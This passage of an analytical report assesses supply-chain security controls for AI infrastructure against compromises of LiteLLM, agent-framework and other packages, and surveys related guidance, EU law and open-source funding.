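Pinning also has to cover build tools and container images. PyPI advises projects to pin GitHub components to a commit hash rather than a movable tag. A pinned hash would have kept the poisoned Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline. Pinned dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March, but in October those users would have needed to pin the image itself.

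The cost is that somebody has to approve every update. If nobody does, the shop keeps running old versions with known flaws.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Pip and uv can ignore packages published within a chosen period, such as the last three days, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. This gives researchers time to find malware before an organisation installs it. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, telnyx and `agent-framework` were gone from PyPI within four hours, so even a one-day delay would have avoided them.

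One objection to delaying installation of new releases is that malware may go unnoticed if everybody waits. An infected user found the March malware only because of its bug. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from the software company Mozilla.ai, argues that it might otherwise have gone undetected for days or weeks. But security companies also scan new packages without waiting for a victim, and PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from trusted researchers. A delay therefore works well against malware that scanners recognize, but poorly against a backdoor as carefully hidden as the one in XZ Utils.

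Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Sysdig recorded the first attack on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw a little over five days after LiteLLM's own advisory. If the fix was available when the advisory appeared, a three-day delay would have let it through in time, but a seven-day delay would not. For LMDeploy, the attack came three and a half days after the project's advisory, so a user with a three-day delay would have had half a day to install a fix.

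Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default, according to PyPI. But this works only if a release is identified as a security fix, and the Transformers flaw described earlier had no CVE entry until 81 days after it was fixed.

In October 2026, LiteLLM announced a private registry that will supply fixes for the most severe flaws before they are released publicly, because attackers with AI agents can work out a flaw from a published patch (LiteLLM, 2026). Registry users will be protected sooner, but everyone else will stay exposed for longer without knowing it.

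### Short-lived publishing credentials

A project that adopts Trusted Publishers specifies on PyPI which build pipeline may receive its short-lived tokens. Setup is free and usually quick, but the pipeline must run on GitHub or another supported service.

LiteLLM was already using Trusted Publishers when the October attacker hijacked its pipeline. The article from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, is therefore too strong in claiming that Trusted Publishers "eliminates the attack vector entirely". According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the hijacked pipeline also kept testing and release in separate repositories and prevented anyone from changing a published container tag.

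Short-lived tokens might not have been enough even in March, because a poisoned scanner inside the publishing job could have requested one and used it immediately. A project therefore also has to run its scanners in a job that isn't allowed to publish.

### Signed build provenance

Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. It lists the build service, the source repository and revision, and the hash of the finished file. SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines levels of assurance for these records. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and prevents it from accessing the signing key, so malicious code in the build can't forge the record.

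Sigstore makes the signing easier because the project has no permanent key to protect. The pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. The pipeline signs the file with a temporary key and then discards the key. The signature goes into a public log, which the project can search for signatures it didn't make.

Provenance would have distinguished the March uploads from real releases, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline. The same is probably true of `agent-framework`. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that version 1.26.1 had no matching release on GitHub. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel, a source archive and a core package of the same version, but the attacker uploaded only a wheel that relied on the previous core package. Attackers had compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in 2026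 with a stolen PyPI token, but Read and colleagues at Wiz have not linked the two compromises.

The October release is harder to detect this way, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built it and gave it a valid signature. A detailed enough record might have listed the malicious repository that Wang describes, but the user would have had to know the correct repository and compare the two. NCSC New Zealand notes that checksums and signatures verify a file against its source but don't reveal changes made before publication.

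### Model signing and bills of materials

Model signing applies the same idea to downloaded models. The Open Source Security Foundation's tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature covers the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template as well as the weights. The signature can't show whether the publisher trained a backdoor into the model. Anyone can sign a malicious model under their own name, so the shop has to know whose signature to expect.

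A bill of materials lists the components of a product or system. For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) groups the recommended information into seven clusters: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. A model's entry should include its producer, version, hash and licence, and any earlier model it was built from. Recording the earlier model would help the shop if researchers found a backdoor in a popular model that thousands of people had since retrained and renamed.

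A bill of materials is useful after an attack, when the shop needs to find every machine that received the compromised package. McMahon's computer had received LiteLLM through another package, and an operator in that position could easily assume that the attack didn't concern them. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe. An accurate one for an affected gateway in March would have named LiteLLM 1.82.8 and given the correct hash of the malicious file.

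When the list is made also matters. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a field to record this, and the G7 guidance explains the difference between lists made before and after a build. A list made from LiteLLM's clean source code in March would have missed the file the attackers added to the package. Tools can generate these lists automatically, so most of the effort goes into keeping them current and using them.

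### Limiting what a compromised component can reach

A sandbox with restricted outbound traffic lets a program contact only approved addresses. The shop's gateway needs its model providers, its database and a few internal services, so the list can be short. An agent that browses the web is much harder to restrict.

This control would have worked especially well against `agent-framework`. According to Read, the malware sent everything to one fixed address on webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. It had no alternative address and didn't retry. If the shop had blocked that site, the malware would still have run, but the credentials would have stayed on the machine. The attacker's free account could record only a limited number of requests, and Wiz confirmed that it captured at most 50. More careful malware could get around the block by sending data through an approved service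 or hiding it in a model's ordinary output.

Separating credentials means giving each program its own key, limited to its own task. This reduces what an intruder can steal and lets an operator revoke one key without disrupting everything else. At LiteLLM, a token that could only propose changes would not have let the October attacker switch off the restrictions on the release repository. That would have made the attack harder, but the attacker might still have used the token to run jobs that collected other secrets.

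Separate settings for each program are not enough if the programs share a machine. The `agent-framework` malware searched the environment settings of up to 300 other processes. It also requested cloud tokens for 12 kinds of Microsoft service, so an operator has to limit the permissions of the machine's cloud identity as well as its stored passwords. Separation requires creating, renewing and revoking many more keys.

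Machines in a cluster can use certificates or secret keys to prove their identity before exchanging messages. This blocks outsiders but not an intruder who has taken over a worker, so developers still need to replace pickle. Attestation has a similar limit, since a machine running approved software can still accept dangerous messages.

### Nine controls against six cases

The table assumes the shop and its suppliers had adopted each control correctly before the attack. "Stopped" means the attacker would have gained nothing useful by the route they used. The model file is a pickle file that steals credentials when loaded, and the container escape uses a malicious image that exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

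| Control | Malicious model file | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework | ShadowMQ | Container escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Limited: blocks later swaps only | Stopped: keeps old version | Stopped: keeps old version | Stopped: keeps old version | Not affected: genuine code is flawed | Limited: blocks swapped images only |
| Three-day package delay | Not affected: not a package | Stopped: gone within 3 hours | Stopped: gone within 2 hours | Stopped: gone within 1 hour | Not affected: may delay the fix | Not affected: not a package |
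| Short-lived publishing credentials | Not affected: not a package | Limited: scanner could request a token | Not affected: pipeline was hijacked | Limited: helps if a token was stolen | Not affected: genuine release | Not affected: no release hijacked |
| Checking build provenance | Not affected: covers software builds | Stopped: upload bypassed pipeline | Limited: only the source looked wrong | Stopped: apparently built elsewhere | Not affected: genuine build | Limited: can reject unknown images |
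| Checking model signatures | Limited: exposes impostors only | Not affected: no model involved | Not affected: no model involved | Not affected: no model involved | Not affected: no model involved | Not affected: no model involved |
| Bill of materials | Limited: finds copies afterwards | Limited: finds affected machines | Limited: finds affected machines | Limited: finds affected machines | Limited: finds unpatched engines | Limited: finds unpatched hosts |
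| Sandbox with outbound limits | Limited: code still runs | Limited: could spread internally | Limited: malware still runs | Stopped: only way out blocked | Limited: contains the intruder | Limited: needs a virtual machine |
| Separate credentials | Limited: fewer keys to steal | Stopped: scanner holds no token | Limited: no owner token to steal | Limited: fewer keys to steal | Limited: fewer keys to steal | Limited: fewer keys on the host |
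| Authentication inside the cluster | Not affected: operator loads the file | Not affected: operator installs it | Not affected: operator installs it | Not affected: operator installs it | Limited: shuts out strangers only | Not affected: attack is inside the image |

Pinning and a short delay do best against hijacked packages, and the shop can adopt both without waiting for its suppliers. They worked equally well against the October release, where the publisher's own safeguards had failed. No control in the table fully stops ShadowMQ or the container escape, because both depend on accidental flaws in genuine software. Those flaws need a fix, so a long delay without an exception for security updates can do more harm than good.

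Some "stopped" entries also depend on luck. The attackers behind `agent-framework` could have added a second address, and a three-day delay would not stop malware that went unnoticed for a week.

### How many projects use these controls

Use of signing is growing from a low base. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that more than 20% of that year's file uploads used Trusted Publishers and 17% included a signed attestation. These figures count uploads, so they don't show how many users check the signatures. NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its catalogue in March 2025, and the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool that April. Neither development shows how common signed models are on Hugging Face.

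Safe formats are more widespread, but they haven't replaced pickle. In the March 2025 survey by Kellas and colleagues, about 55% of popular Hugging Face repositories had no pickle model, though some of those may have used other unsafe formats.

In a 2021 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organizations, 47% said they produced or used software bills of materials. CISA reported in July 2026 that more organizations now do so and that the tools have improved greatly. Bills of materials that cover models and datasets are newer, and the G7 published its detailed recommendations for them only in May 2026.

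### Official guidance and binding law

Most official documents on AI supply chains are advisory. On October 16, 2025, Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), published the joint guidance cited earlier from New Zealand. The guidance, whose co-signers include the US National Security Agency, recommends model formats that can't run code, bills of materials, signed drivers and firmware, and separate management networks. It lets each organization decide which measures to prioritize.

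In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published voluntary secure development practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A), which include checking a model's origin and integrity before using it. The G7 recommendations of May 12, 2026 are expressly "not mandatory". CISA's document of July 29, 2026, which replaces a 2021 version and has co-authors from more than a dozen countries, also creates no new requirements. A customer can make any of this guidance binding by writing it into a contract. CISA can set binding deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, but those deadlines don't apply to private companies.

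The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, reporting duties start on September 11, 2026 and most other duties on December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month after the fuller notice.

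The Act covers incidents in which an attacker puts malicious code into a product, as the October attacker did. Whether LiteLLM's free version counts as a commercial product depends on how the company makes money from it. Manufacturers must also prepare a bill of materials for their technical documentation, though they don't have to publish it. The most serious breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

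People who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project, or publish their own without commercial activity, have no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they can't be fined. The shop uses software to run its own service and doesn't sell it, so the Act would help the shop mainly by making its suppliers more careful.

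The G7 recommendations are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act contains parallel obligations that will bind companies once they take effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The law firm thinks the G7 lists could help companies comply with some of these obligations.

### Who should pay for open-source security

The law protects volunteers from most penalties but doesn't fund their work. PyPI's incident report ends by asking companies for money to support security work. The two security specialists who wrote it have jobs at the Python Software Foundation that depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project supported by large technology companies.

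Many maintainers argue that the companies profiting from their software should pay to secure it. Nick Wellnhofer, then the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a library for reading structured text, said in June 2025 that handling security reports took hours every week. Wellnhofer stopped keeping reported flaws secret until a fix was ready and began treating them like any other bug. That September, the organizations behind several package indexes, including PyPI, published a joint statement asking heavy commercial users to pay a fairer share of the costs.

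Companies can answer that open-source licences require no payment, and that many of them already contribute code, staff or grants. A single company also has little reason to pay for something its competitors use for free. That is an argument for public funding, such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency provides. But public money can come with conditions. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation withdrew from a $1.5 million US government grant to develop automatic screening of PyPI uploads, because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes.

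More money would help PyPI screen packages faster, which protects every user, and would help projects with one tired maintainer. It would have made less difference in several of the cases above, including LiteLLM, which a company runs, and `agent-framework`, which Microsoft publishes. The October attack succeeded because LiteLLM's staff left an exposed key active and had given an experimental tool an owner's token.

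Paying customers may also get better protection than users of the free version. LiteLLM reported that customers using its private enterprise release were unaffected in October. Companies need revenue, but if the safest version is private, projects that depend on the free one face more risk.

As a partial compromise, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to take care when choosing open-source components, report the flaws they find to the maintainers and share any fix they write. It doesn't require them to pay the maintainers, who still need time to review and publish any fix.
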